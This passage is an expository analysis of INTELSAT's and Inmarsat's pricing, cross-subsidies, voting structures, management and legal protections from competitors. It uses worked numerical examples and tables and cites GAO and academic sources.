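Johnson's figures suggest a markup of about 94 percent in the United States. In 1987 COMSAT agreed to charge AT&T $875 a month, starting in 1988, for a digital half-circuit that cost $450 from INTELSAT on a five-year contract. The price probably did not include the use of ground stations, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required COMSAT to price them separately. But COMSAT had fixed its prices for ten years regardless of inflation or changes in INTELSAT's charges, so some of the markup compensated it for risk. COMSAT also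 had its own costs to cover, and the FCC regulated both its prices and its rate of return.

The gap between the satellite charge and the price of a call was much wider. Johnson assumes that a circuit was in use 15 percent of the time, or about 6,480 minutes a month. Two half-circuits at $390 each then cost about 12 cents per minute of conversation. American carriers collected an average of $1.16 a minute on outgoing international calls in 1987, so INTELSAT's charge was about a tenth of the retail price. The other nine-tenths covered ground stations, the telephone networks in both countries and the foreign carrier's share of the revenue, as well as markup. If INTELSAT had cut its charge by 10 percent and every company in the chain had passed on the saving, the caller's bill would have fallen by only about 1 percent.

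American carriers wanted to buy capacity directly from INTELSAT and avoid COMSAT's markup, but the FCC refused to allow this in 1984. According to Frieden, the FCC reasoned that the United States needed a single Signatory to coordinate with INTELSAT and that direct purchases would not save the carriers much. An appeals court let the decision stand in 1986.

Prices in 1988 suggest that the FCC was closer to right about callers than about carriers. Johnson projected that AT&T would have 2,023 digital half-circuits with INTELSAT in mid-1989. If AT&T had saved the full $425 difference on each, it would have gained about $10 million a year, so it had good reason to object. But with four conversations on each half-circuit, the saving would have been less than two cents a minute, which AT&T's customers would hardly have noticed.

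By 1996 more than 70 countries besides the United States let users buy directly from INTELSAT and receive its bills, though some may have limited this to companies they had chosen. COMSAT was still the only American company that could do so. Frieden thought by then that the FCC would no longer defend COMSAT's exclusive position, and in 1999 the FCC opened direct access to other American companies.

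### One charge for each type of use

INTELSAT's treaty required it to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use. The Board of Governors proposed general rules on charges, the Meeting of Signatories adopted them, and the Assembly of Parties, in which every member state had a seat, reviewed them for discrimination. To meet the requirement, INTELSAT divided the cost of its whole worldwide system by the number of circuits it expected to sell, with adjustments for the type of service and ground station. Inmarsat's convention had a similar rule for Signatories but let its Council set a different rate for other users.

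Suppose a system has two routes and charges every user the same price per unit of traffic. The busy route carries 90 units that cost $1 each, and the thin route carries 10 units that cost $6 each. The total cost is $150 for 100 units, so the price is $1.50 per unit. Users of the busy route pay 50 cents more per unit than their traffic costs, or $45 in all, which covers the shortfall of $4.50 per unit on the thin route.

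| Route | Units | Cost per unit | Price per unit | Paid above or below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 90 | $1.00 | $1.50 | +$45 |
| Thin | 10 | $6.00 | $1.50 | −$45 |

The members' returns did not undo this transfer. Each member's ownership share followed its use of the system, so members on the busy and thin routes got back about the same amount for each unit they had bought, and both still paid the average cost.

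The rule mainly favored countries with little international traffic, many of them poor. Regulation's article describes equal rates for large and small users as a way to help developing countries. The burden on other users could be light because traffic was concentrated on a few routes. At the end of 1987, 58 percent of INTELSAT's full-time circuits linked the United States and Canada with either Western Europe or Japan, Hong Kong and Korea. But rivals could take customers from a busy route by charging less than the average rate.

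It is harder to say whether callers in poor countries benefited. INTELSAT charged these countries' Signatories a low wholesale price, but the uniform charge did not oblige them to lower the price of a call, and a Signatory with a monopoly could keep the saving. Some of that money may have gone into the national telephone network or the government's budget, so the country may have benefited even if callers did not.

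The example also assumes that the thin route costs $6 a unit. Most of a satellite's cost does not depend on how many ground stations use it, and Frieden puts the cost of serving one more station at close to zero once the satellite is in place. Suppose $50 of the thin route's $60 is its share of fixed costs that INTELSAT would pay anyway. The route then adds only $10 to total costs and brings in $15. Without it, users of the busy route would have to cover $140 and would pay about $1.56 a unit, so the thin route makes them slightly better off.

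The calculation would be less favorable where INTELSAT needed an extra satellite mainly for thin routes, because the satellite's whole cost would then be additional. The size and even the direction of the subsidy therefore depended on which costs INTELSAT could have avoided. Johnson warned that formulas for dividing shared costs were arbitrary, and he suspected that some subsidies ran from poor countries to rich ones. When a cable broke, for instance, INTELSAT charged an average of $572 a month for each half-circuit of emergency backup. This was slightly less than the price of an ordinary digital half-circuit rented month to month, and the cables mostly served busy routes.

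### Ways around the uniform charge

The rule applied to each type of use, so prices depended heavily on how INTELSAT defined the types. It gave discounts for large purchases and long contracts, and it charged more for service to small ground stations, which placed heavier demands on the satellite. These terms were open to everyone, but in practice large and permanent customers paid less.

Digital circuits had a similar effect. Everyone could buy a digital half-circuit for $450 a month, but the equipment that fitted four conversations onto it was most economical on busy routes. A large carrier could therefore pay about $113 per conversation while a small one still paid $370 for an analog half-circuit. Johnson noted that newer equipment could combine traffic to as many as four destinations, which might extend the savings to routes with little traffic.

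In the mid-1980s INTELSAT proposed a 50 percent discount on digital service in the Caribbean, where a private rival planned to operate. Johnson thought the discount might have broken the treaty, but no INTELSAT member objected. COMSAT withdrew its application to offer the service only after US government agencies, worried about unfair competition, pressured it. The members were evidently willing to relax the treaty's pricing rule when a rival threatened their business.

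Johnson wanted INTELSAT to give up worldwide averaging. He proposed lower prices where customers had good alternatives and higher prices where they did not, as long as each service covered at least the extra cost of providing it. He accepted that developing countries would generally pay more than under averaging. But he expected cheaper satellites to limit or prevent actual increases, and he pointed out that satellite charges were a small part of what callers paid. Frieden opposed this kind of pricing because the highest rates would go to users with little traffic and few other ways to reach the rest of the world.

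### Did wide connection benefit everyone?

Frieden defends averaging partly as a matter of fairness to poor countries. He also argues that a communications network becomes more valuable to its existing users as it reaches more places, a benefit economists call a network externality. A network of 100 countries has 4,950 possible pairs, and one more member adds another 100. But the newcomer considers only its own benefit when deciding whether to join.

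Suppose joining costs a country $1,200 a year and is worth $500 to it, while each of the 100 existing members values the new link at $10 a year. The total benefit is $1,500, which exceeds the cost, but the country will not join if it has to pay the full $1,200. If the existing members together contribute $800, the newcomer pays $400 and gains $100, and the existing members together gain $200. Pricing thin routes below cost can therefore benefit even the members who fund it.

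Frieden adds that common technical standards let ground station manufacturers make fewer models in larger numbers, which lowered costs for everyone. This benefit came from having one widely used system and did not depend on a uniform charge, except to the extent that low charges brought in more countries.

The argument is sound in principle, but Frieden does not estimate how much users on busy routes valued links they might never use. If each existing member in the example valued the new link at only $5, the total benefit would be $1,000, less than the cost of joining. The argument is also a clearer case for helping countries connect than for charging them the same price for every circuit afterwards. INTELSAT could have offered each country a few cheap circuits and charged more for the rest. A single rate did, however, spare members from bargaining over which countries deserved help.

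### How INTELSAT learned what users needed

As a wholesaler, INTELSAT had limited knowledge of the people who used its satellites. Hahn and Kroszner's *Lost in Space* lists uses of satellite services ranging from telephone calls and faxes to gathering sales figures from a company's scattered outlets, and INTELSAT's circuits could carry any of these. According to Johnson, INTELSAT could not easily tell how customers used their digital circuits, or even how many conversations they fitted onto each.

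Demand for circuits grew more slowly than telephone traffic. Traffic between the United States and ten other countries, nine of them European, rose almost eightfold between 1975 and 1986, while the number of half-circuits in use over the Atlantic rose only about 6.3-fold between 1975 and 1987. Each circuit carried more traffic because cheap night rates, fax machines and computer links had spread calls and data over more of the day. The telephone companies could see this in their own records, but INTELSAT saw mainly the orders for circuits.

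Much of INTELSAT's information about demand came from its Global Traffic Meeting, where participants estimated each year how much capacity they would need. Johnson found these estimates "quite inaccurate" and usually too high. INTELSAT's Director General, its chief executive, made separate projections that were 74 percent of the meeting's forecast for 1993 and 68 percent for 2000. Signatories may have had a reason to guess high, because a Signatory that ran short of circuits bore the consequences itself, while all the owners shared the cost of unused capacity.

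Forecasts could also change abruptly. In August 1987 INTELSAT expected 27,200 analog half-circuits to be in use at the end of 1989, but by November it expected 55,700. The technology had hardly changed, but the Board of Governors apparently thought the Director General had been too optimistic about how quickly customers would go digital. The speed of the switch depended largely on those customers' plans, which INTELSAT had to learn through the Signatories.

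AT&T was one of INTELSAT's most important customers. It used about 20 percent of INTELSAT's half-circuits, and its foreign partners needed another 20 percent for the other ends of the same circuits. Together they accounted for almost a third of INTELSAT's revenue. But AT&T negotiated with COMSAT, rather than INTELSAT, over how much of its growing traffic would go by satellite, how quickly it could switch to digital circuits and how many conversations it could put on each. COMSAT had its own profits to consider, and its interests did not always match those of the other owners.

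Users that were not Signatories had only a slow way to complain to INTELSAT. Under the treaty, they could send a complaint through the Board to the Meeting of Signatories, which met once a year and could only express its views. Signatories made up both bodies, so a broadcaster complaining about its own Signatory would have had to make its case to other Signatories.

The business links INTELSAT introduced in 1984 reached almost to customers' premises, and direct purchasing gave it more contact with the companies that used its capacity. It also tried to act faster when competition required it. GAO cites a 1996 press report that INTELSAT expected to complete the contract process for a new Asian television satellite in three months instead of the usual six to twelve.

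## How members voted and who managed the system

COMSAT used INTELSAT more than any other Signatory did, so it owned the largest share and cast the most votes. It also managed the satellites for the other members. European governments accepted both arrangements in 1964, when they could not yet build or launch their own communications satellites. The permanent treaty of 1971 ended COMSAT's veto immediately and its role as manager after six years. Inmarsat's founders spread votes more evenly from the beginning.

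### The interim committee of 1964

Until 1973 the Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed INTELSAT. A member's votes equaled its ownership share, which negotiators had set from forecasts of telephone traffic. According to the United States' *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), a proposal for the permanent treaty, experts met in Rome in 1963 and in Montreal in April 1964 to estimate how much of the long-distance telephone traffic of 1968 would suit satellites. They could not properly allow for television and data, or for places that would get modern communications only once satellites reached them.

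Forethought puts the resulting American share at 60.1 percent. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. American officials had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first talks, partly because they expected both to demand one vote per country. They had also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans.

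Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority and required the American votes plus at least 12.5 percent from other members. If members had not agreed after 60 days, decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches needed only 8.5 percent in addition to the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, and the Europeans held the remaining 31.4 percent.

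| Members in favor | Votes | Important decision | Satellites, budgets, contracts and launches after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 60.1% | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Japan and Australia | 68.6% | Fails | Passes |
| The same four plus Europeans with 4% | 72.6% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.9% | Fails | Fails |

The Europeans could therefore block any important decision as long as almost all of them voted together. After 60 days, they also needed the support of Canada, Japan or Australia to stop a launch or a contract. The United States could wait out European opposition on these matters but could never act alone.

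New members could together hold up to 17 percent, and every founder's share shrank in proportion to make room. At that limit the Europeans would have had about 26 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia about 7 percent. Those three could then no longer supply the 8.5 percent, but the newcomers could have supplied the full 12.5 percent without any European votes. This would have been difficult to arrange because a country with a small share had to combine with others to win a seat on the committee. American officials acknowledged in 1967 that a number of small members had no representative there.

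Forethought states that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But 83 percent of the starting share of 60.1 percent is 49.9 percent, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. A starting share of 60.8 percent would fit. The United States could veto important decisions whatever the size of its share, so the difference would matter only for questions that a simple majority could settle. The United States could decide those alone with 50.5 percent but not with 49.9.

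### What the United States proposed and what it got

American officials wanted to keep most of this system. They argued that members should judge INTELSAT largely by how well it used capital and technology to provide cheap, reliable service, and that it therefore needed a different form of cooperation from other international bodies. Votes on the governing board would depend on investment, and substantive decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The Americans offered an assembly of all members so that small members could be heard. But in a February 1969 position paper, they wanted to limit its decisions to a few matters, such as replacing the manager and amending the agreements.

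The other members gained much more. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise during the second conference in 1970, and a working group turned it into a draft treaty.

| Matter | American proposals, 1967–1969 | Treaty of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes one board member could cast | 50% | 40% |
| Assembly decisions of substance | A majority of members, holding two-thirds of the shares | Two-thirds of the states voting, with one vote each |
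| Manager | COMSAT, under a renewable contract | COMSAT for six years, then INTELSAT's own Director General |

Katkin says INTELSAT had a four-level structure because it was both a treaty organization and a commercial business. States had equal votes in the Assembly of Parties, and their telecommunications bodies had equal votes in the Meeting of Signatories. The Board of Governors, where votes were weighted by use of the system, supervised the Director General.

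### The Assembly of Parties and the Meeting of Signatories

The Assembly of Parties was the "principal organ" in the United Nations text of the treaty, but it had little control over the business. It normally met every two years. It could give only views and recommendations on general policy and long-term objectives, and the treaty barred each body from interfering with another's powers. The Assembly could not, for example, cancel a satellite the Board had ordered.

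It did have the final word on some political questions. It decided on treaty amendments and formal relations with states and other organizations, and it could expel a state that broke its obligations. It also had to approve specialized services, such as navigation or broadcasting directly to the public, before INTELSAT began buying equipment for them.

Substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, and a quorum was a majority of all members. INTELSAT had 139 members in 1996, so 70 states could hold a meeting and 47 votes were enough to pass a decision, even though those 47 states might have owned very little of the organization.

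Member states also had to ratify treaty amendments. An amendment took effect if two-thirds of the states ratified it and their Signatories held two-thirds of the investment shares, or if 85 percent of the states ratified it, regardless of shares. With 139 members, 119 states could therefore have changed the treaty against the wishes of the other 20, even if those 20 owned most of the organization. An amendment lapsed if it did not meet either threshold in time to take effect within 18 months of the Assembly's approval.

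Under Article VIII(e) of the treaty, "Each Signatory shall have one vote" in the Meeting of Signatories, so COMSAT had the same vote there as a Signatory with the minimum share. Forethought's summary table differs from the treaty and lists the Meeting as voting by use. As in the Assembly, decisions of substance needed two-thirds of those present and voting.

The Signatories also set general rules for approving ground stations and allotting capacity. On these matters, as on charges and the capital ceiling, they acted on the Board's recommendation. A majority of small Signatories could therefore reject a proposal on charges, but could not simply write its own. The Meeting had more independent influence when it set the minimum share that entitled a Signatory to a seat on the Board.

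### The Board of Governors

The Board decided which satellites to build, approved budgets and contracts, set charges within the general rules, and appointed the Director General. It met at least four times a year. A Signatory could obtain a seat in three ways:

- by holding at least the minimum share, which at the outset was the share of the thirteenth-largest Signatory;
- by joining one or more other Signatories to reach that minimum together;
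- by joining at least four others from the same region, whatever their combined share, with no more than two such groups from one region and five in total.

The Meeting of Signatories adjusted the minimum every year to keep the number of governors at about twenty, not counting the regional groups. A full Board would therefore have had around 25 governors. The regional seats gave countries with almost no traffic a place in the discussion but few votes.

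A governor's votes came only from the part of the investment share that reflected international traffic and the few domestic links that the treaty treated as international. A Signatory that owned 5 percent of INTELSAT, with 2 points of that from leases for ordinary domestic service, would have paid 5 percent of the capital but had votes for only 3 percent. The rule discouraged countries from gaining influence over the international system through their domestic use. It probably changed few results, because domestic leases were a small part of INTELSAT's business.

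No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the Board. INTELSAT divided any excess equally among the other governors, which favored the smallest. If one governor represented 50 percent and twenty others shared the rest, the ten excess points would give each of the twenty an extra half point. A governor with 10 percent would rise to 10.5 percent, while one with 0.5 percent would rise to 1 percent. The largest member would still have to supply half of the capital, though it cast only 40 percent of the votes.

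The governors had to try to agree unanimously. If they failed, a decision of substance needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. On procedural questions, each governor had one vote and a simple majority decided.

Take a Board of 25 on which COMSAT casts the maximum of 40 percent:

| Governors in favor | Votes in favor | Result |
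|---|---|---|
| COMSAT and two others with 30% between them | 70% | Fails, because only three governors approve |
| COMSAT and three others with 27% between them | 67% | Passes |
| All except COMSAT and two governors with 1% each | 58% | Passes, because 22 governors approve |
| All except COMSAT and three governors with 1% each | 57% | Fails |

COMSAT could no longer block a decision by itself. Blocking a decision of substance took four governors with more than a third of the votes, so even at the cap of 40 percent COMSAT needed three other governors to withhold their approval, though they could hold very few votes. The same rule protected COMSAT and other large members from a coalition of small ones. By the mid-1990s COMSAT owned only about a fifth of INTELSAT, so the cap no longer had any effect, and COMSAT needed allies with considerable votes of their own.

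### From COMSAT to a Director General

As manager during the interim period, COMSAT ordered satellites, arranged launches and negotiated contracts under the committee's policies. The United States argued for keeping COMSAT as manager because of its experience and the need for continuity, and INTELSAT's early results gave that argument some support.

The other members had good reasons to object. COMSAT, a private company with American shareholders, was negotiating on their behalf, often with American manufacturers, and it knew far more than they did about costs and designs. Its interests as a customer and as the US Signatory could also differ from those of the organization. In 1967 the Americans offered to have COMSAT employ qualified staff from member countries, which suggests that other members were already unhappy about the nationality of its staff.

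Under the same proposal, COMSAT would have been almost impossible to remove as manager. The governing board would have had to recommend a new manager by two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of assembly members holding two-thirds of the shares would then have had to approve the change. COMSAT had far more than a third of the votes and shares, so it could have vetoed its own dismissal. By the end of January 1969, the Federal Communications Commission had drafted a paper called "Manager - Fall Back Position", so officials in Washington evidently knew they might not get their way.

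The treaty replaced COMSAT as manager in stages. When it took effect in February 1973, the Board had to appoint a Secretary General, who took over accounts, budgets, billing and traffic forecasts. COMSAT kept the technical work under a six-year contract. It recommended research, evaluated bids, negotiated satellite and launch contracts, and ran the control centers. INTELSAT reimbursed all its costs and paid it a fixed annual fee. Because the fee was fixed, COMSAT had no reason to inflate spending, but full reimbursement also left it little reason to economize.

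The Secretary General could attend COMSAT's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise COMSAT. Signatories could nominate technical specialists to help assess satellite designs, and the Board chose among them with COMSAT's agreement. These provisions let the other members observe work they did not yet control and helped their engineers learn how to do it.

A Director General had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT from then on. Meanwhile, the Board studied how to organize INTELSAT's own staff, with reports by at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. The Assembly had to adopt a structure by February 1978, and COMSAT's contract ended a year later.

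The Board appointed the Director General and the Assembly confirmed the choice, but the Board alone could dismiss a Director General for cause. The treaty required the Director General to contract out technical and operational work as far as practicable, with due regard to cost and competence. COMSAT could still compete for this work, but it was no longer guaranteed a role as intermediary between the Board and the suppliers.

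### Contracts and inventions

Building satellites brought work and expertise to the countries whose companies won the contracts. Under the interim agreements, according to Forethought, members could expect contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies matched competitors on price and quality. The 1971 treaty dropped the reference to investment. INTELSAT had to invite bids from around the world and choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If several bids were equally good, it had to choose the one that would most encourage worldwide competition.

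A small owner has a strong incentive to ask INTELSAT to buy from its own country's companies, even at a higher price. Suppose an American company offers a satellite for $50 million and a company in another member country offers the same satellite for $55 million. If that country's Signatory owns 5 percent of INTELSAT, it pays $250,000 of the extra $5 million, while a domestic company receives a $55 million order. If COMSAT, the American Signatory, owns 40 percent, it pays $2 million of the extra cost and the American company loses the sale. Every small owner could make the same request for its own industry, but if INTELSAT agreed each time, all members would pay more for satellites.

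Even with open bidding, American companies had a large advantage in the early years in any competition for a complete satellite. Forethought dates the first European communications satellite, the Franco-German Symphonie, to 1974 and the first European launcher to 1979. European companies probably had better prospects as suppliers of parts. The preference for competition could help a newcomer that had caught up, but not one that was still more expensive.

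Sharing inventions was another way to help members catch up. Under the interim agreements, members had free access to inventions and technical data. INTELSAT's Board later set the policy on acquiring and distributing rights to them, and COMSAT's duties as manager included making those rights available to Signatories and others. US export controls limited what could be shared. Forethought notes that INTELSAT, as an international organization, had trouble getting technical information from US military satellite programs.

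Inmarsat's treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976), shows in detail how sharing could work without taking inventions away from their makers. Suppose a British company develops a new ship antenna under a research contract from Inmarsat:

1. The company normally keeps the ownership of the invention.
2. Inmarsat receives the technical information without further payment.
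3. Inmarsat may pass it to Signatories, and to companies in member countries, which may use it free of charge with Inmarsat's satellites.
4. A company that wants to use it with a different satellite system needs the owner's permission.

The British company may also have used an older invention of its own in the antenna. Inmarsat could use that invention only on fair and reasonable terms, and only as far as it needed to rebuild or modify what it had bought. Companies probably raised their bids somewhat to make up for lost license fees, but they kept the wider market. Inmarsat's Council could depart from the sharing rules if insisting on them would have harmed Inmarsat.

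Inmarsat awarded contracts on the same basis as INTELSAT. Its convention allowed exceptions to open bidding in a few cases, including contracts worth $50,000 or less, emergencies, and equipment that only one supplier could provide.

### Inmarsat's Assembly, Council and Directorate

Inmarsat had three bodies and INTELSAT had four, because Inmarsat had no separate meeting of all Signatories. Each state had one vote in Inmarsat's Assembly, which normally met every two years. The Assembly mostly made recommendations, but it decided on amendments and expulsions, and its approval was required for satellites intended mainly for distress, safety or position-finding services. It also elected four members of the Council.

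Inmarsat's Council had 22 members and met at least three times a year. Eighteen seats went to the Signatories, or groups of them, with the largest shares. The Assembly, where governments voted, elected the other four members regardless of investment, aiming for fair geographical representation and taking account of the interests of developing countries. At INTELSAT, small users could instead obtain a seat by forming a group.

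If Inmarsat's Council could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed the approval of a majority of members who together held two-thirds of the votes. In a Council of 22, that meant at least 12 members. INTELSAT's Board could override a large minority of votes when all but three governors agreed. Inmarsat's Council had no such option, so members with more than a third of the votes could always block a substantive decision, even if there were only two of them.

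Inmarsat capped a Signatory's votes at 25 percent, but treated the excess more fairly than INTELSAT did. A Signatory with 30 percent of the investment could offer the extra five points to the other members. It lost the votes but recovered the capital if they bought the shares, and kept the votes if nobody wanted them. Only a Signatory that refused to offer its excess lost votes while paying for the shares, and the Council then divided those votes equally among its other members. COMSAT, with 23 percent in 1996, was just below the cap.

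A Director General led Inmarsat's staff, the Directorate, from the beginning, so Inmarsat never had to replace a national company as manager. The Council appointed the Director General for six years. The appointment stood unless more than a third of the member states objected in writing within 60 days, so there was no need to wait for the Assembly to meet. The Council could dismiss the Director General on its own authority but had to report its reasons to the Assembly. The Council also required the Director General to hire contractors when that was more advantageous than using Inmarsat's own staff.

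### The Soviet Union as a member of Inmarsat

The Soviet Union had stayed out of INTELSAT but joined Inmarsat, where expected traffic with ships gave it one of the largest shares. The initial shares listed in the convention add up to 101.45 percent, so Inmarsat had to scale them to 100 when the agreement took effect.

| State | Share in the list | Share after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.00% | 16.8% |
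| United Kingdom | 12.00% | 11.8% |
| Soviet Union, with Byelorussia and Ukraine | 11.00% | 10.8% |
| Norway | 9.50% | 9.4% |
| Japan | 8.45% | 8.3% |

The scaled figures apply only if every listed state joined with the share the negotiators had given it. The 11 percent was a starting share that could soon change, because signatories could agree to exchange parts of their shares before the treaty took effect, and later shares were based on use of the system.

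On these figures the Soviet Union was the third-largest owner, and the size of its investment entitled it to a Council seat. Neither it nor the United States had a veto. Even the American and British shares together came to less than 29 percent, so it took at least three members to block a decision by votes. Adding the shares of Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria and Cuba would have brought the Soviet total to only about 14 percent.

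The Soviet Union had more influence over whether Inmarsat was created. The convention could take effect only after states with 95 percent of the initial shares had joined. Any of the five states with the largest shares could have delayed it by staying out, at least until others agreed to take over its share. The convention would have failed if it had not taken effect by 3 September 1979, and it took effect only seven weeks before that deadline.

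Inmarsat was also less visibly American. INTELSAT's treaty placed its headquarters in Washington and made the US government the keeper of the treaty, while the head of the United Nations' maritime agency kept Inmarsat's. INTELSAT's treaty was written in English, French and Spanish, and Inmarsat's convention added Russian. These arrangements probably made membership easier for Moscow to accept, though the distribution of votes more directly addressed its earlier objection to American control.

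### How quickly members could decide

Forethought reports that the interim committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but gives no count. The voting rules could shape a decision even if nobody called a vote, so unanimity did not necessarily mean that members had the same preferences. After 60 days, the United States could pass a budget or a contract with Canadian, Japanese and Australian support. The Europeans knew this, so they had good reason to settle for a compromise, and COMSAT could avoid the 60-day wait by offering one.

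INTELSAT covered the globe within five years of its creation, while one member, COMSAT, held most of the votes and managed the work. This suggests that seeking unanimity did not delay the main program much. However, the early choices were relatively easy because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed and no other member had a competing design.

Later delays arose partly because the Assembly met every two years. A specialized service that missed one meeting could wait almost two years for approval unless members called an extraordinary session. INTELSAT's slow contract process is weaker evidence that consensus slowed decisions, because open bidding and technical evaluation would have taken time under any voting system.

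Some decisions required unanimity. INTELSAT could build separate satellites for particular countries or specialized uses, but it could finance them jointly only if all Signatories agreed. If any Signatory refused, the countries that wanted the satellites had to pay for them and own them. This protected members from funding projects they did not need, but it made joint investment in new services very difficult. Slow decisions were later one of the arguments for turning both organizations into companies.

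Changing Inmarsat's treaty took longest. Members had to receive three months' notice before the Council considered an amendment, and the Assembly normally had to wait at least six months after receiving the Council's views. Two-thirds of the states, representing two-thirds of the shares, then had to ratify the amendment, which took effect 120 days later. Even if states ratified it immediately, the process would normally take about thirteen months. The amendment extending service to land users was still short of ratifications after seven years. It remained pending because Inmarsat's convention set no deadline, but it would have lapsed under INTELSAT's 18-month limit.

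## Legal protection from competitors and how it eroded

INTELSAT could make decisions slowly and charge a uniform price as long as its customers had few alternatives. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker 2005, GAO testimony to Congress) describes INTELSAT as essentially an international monopoly, although the treaty allowed domestic satellites and, under certain conditions, other systems. The legal protection from competitors came partly from the treaties and partly from national regulators, and it weakened steadily from 1979 onward.

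### The test of significant economic harm

The most direct protection was Article XIV(d) of INTELSAT's treaty. It covered separate systems, meaning satellites outside INTELSAT that carried international public traffic. A member state that wanted to set up or use such a system first had to give INTELSAT the details and consult it on two questions:

1. Would the system interfere technically with INTELSAT's satellites?
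2. Would it cause "significant economic harm" to INTELSAT's global system?

The Board of Governors studied the plan and advised the Assembly of Parties, which made the finding. Katkin calls this a veto but thinks INTELSAT probably could not have enforced it against a determined member. The treaty describes the Assembly's findings as recommendations, so "veto" seems too strong. The test had more force in national law. In the United States, the FCC licensed a new system only on condition that INTELSAT found no significant harm, so American companies could not ignore a finding that their government might have disregarded.

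Several companies that passed the test told GAO that they had to reveal sensitive business plans to INTELSAT, a future competitor. COMSAT replied that the filings contained nothing INTELSAT could exploit.

Article 8 of Inmarsat's convention set a similar test, whose economic part covered maritime communications but not safety services. This test was probably less useful to Inmarsat than INTELSAT's was to INTELSAT, because Inmarsat still had no worldwide rival in 1996.

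### Why a uniform price needed protection

Supporters justified the economic test as a defense against cream-skimming, in which a rival serves only the most profitable customers. INTELSAT was vulnerable to this because it charged the same rate on busy and thin routes. In the earlier example, 90 busy-route units cost $1 each, 10 thin-route units cost $6 each, and everyone pays $1.50 per unit. A rival with the same costs could profitably charge $1.20 on the busy route. Even a less efficient rival, with costs of $1.30 per unit, could undercut INTELSAT on that route.

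If the rival wins 60 of the 90 busy-route units, INTELSAT keeps 30 busy-route units that cost $30 in total and 10 thin-route units that cost $60 in total. It now has to recover $90 from 40 units, so its price rises from $1.50 to $2.25 per unit. The remaining busy-route customers have even more reason to leave, and if they all do, thin-route users must pay the full $6 per unit.

This calculation assumes that INTELSAT saves $1 for every unit it loses. In practice a satellite costs almost as much to run half empty as full, so INTELSAT would save less and the price would rise further.

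| Situation | Units | Total cost | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival enters | 100 | $150 | $1.50 |
| After entry, if costs fall with traffic | 40 | $90 | $2.25 |
| After entry, if half of the busy route's cost is fixed | 40 | $120 | $3.00 |
| After entry, if all costs are fixed | 40 | $150 | $3.75 |

Fixed costs would also help INTELSAT compete, because selling otherwise idle capacity costs almost nothing. It could match the rival's price on the busy route, but only by abandoning the uniform rate. If it charged $1.20 there and kept all 90 units, it would collect $108. Users of the thin route would have to cover the other $42 of the original cost, or $4.20 a unit. The thin route would lose most of its subsidy even though INTELSAT had kept its customers.

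The outcome is much milder in a growing market. If busy-route traffic grows by 60 units and the rival wins only the new traffic, INTELSAT keeps its original 100 units and can still charge $1.50, so its customers pay no more than before. The price could have fallen to about $1.31, the average cost, if INTELSAT had carried the extra traffic. The real market was more like this example, since GAO found in 1996 that INTELSAT's telephone business was still growing while its share of international traffic declined considerably.

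A levy could also have paid for thin routes without keeping rivals out. A charge of 50 cents on every busy-route unit, whichever system carried it, would have raised the same $45 as the uniform price. But INTELSAT had no power to tax its competitors, so its members would have had to create and enforce the levy themselves.

### Taxes, lawsuits and orbital positions

Both organizations were exempt from tax on their earnings. INTELSAT's treaty also exempted its property from direct national taxes and its satellites from customs duties. Frieden estimates that privileges and immunities together saved millions of dollars. An American company with a profit equal to INTELSAT's target return for 1993 would have owed about $95 million to $106 million in federal tax. The real advantage was smaller because governments could tax Signatories on their share of the earnings, as the United States taxed COMSAT.

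INTELSAT also had easier access to money than its rivals, since it could raise capital from its Signatories as well as borrow. The Alliance for Competitive International Satellite Services, a coalition of seven companies, told GAO that private operators had trouble raising capital and paid considerably higher interest rates.

INTELSAT's legal immunity was harder to value. Courts could not hear lawsuits against it, make it produce documents or testimony, or seize its assets to satisfy a judgment. The Signatories' representatives had immunity for their official acts. INTELSAT and its owners could therefore make joint decisions about competitors that might have exposed ordinary companies to antitrust claims.

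Both organizations also had faster access to orbital positions. Only about 120 to 180 geostationary satellites can use the same frequency without interfering. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, registers their positions, and the first applicant normally has the stronger claim. The FCC forwarded INTELSAT's applications within one or two days. It reviewed applications from American companies before forwarding them, and took more than five years on average to license the first two companies with international geostationary systems.

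COMSAT objected that the FCC could have forwarded those applications at any time. If so, much of the handicap came from American procedure, and the US government could have removed it without changing the treaty. In 1996 INTELSAT had 24 satellites and held 31 orbital positions, and it had applied for ten more.

### Owners who licensed their rivals

A satellite operator needs permission in each country to use radio frequencies, set up ground stations and connect to the telephone network. According to FCC data in GAO's report, the Signatory was also the regulator that made these decisions in 71 percent of INTELSAT's member countries. In another 14 percent, the two were separate but related. A competitor therefore often had to ask one of INTELSAT's owners for a license.

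Private operators told GAO that countries had kept them out in several ways:

- licensing ground stations only if they used INTELSAT's satellites;
- charging prohibitive fees for the small ground stations that private systems often used;
- refusing connections to the national telephone network;
- denying or restricting access to radio frequencies.

GAO argued that Signatories had a reason to favor INTELSAT because they shared in its earnings, but for most of them this reason was weak. If a rival took $10 million of revenue from INTELSAT, a Signatory with 1 percent of the shares would have lost at most $100,000. It could lose much more at home if customers bypassed its ground stations and stopped paying its markup. A Signatory might therefore have opposed foreign satellite operators even if it owned no part of INTELSAT.

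Control over national markets was probably the most valuable protection, because even a company that had satisfied INTELSAT needed a license in every country it wanted to serve. COMSAT questioned whether financial motives had much effect on licensing and pointed to the growth of other systems. GAO had not surveyed each country's rules, so it could not say how common the restrictions were, but it reported that PanAmSat, the largest private American rival, had sought access for more than ten years and could still serve fewer countries than INTELSAT had members.

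### Regional systems and the American decision of 1984

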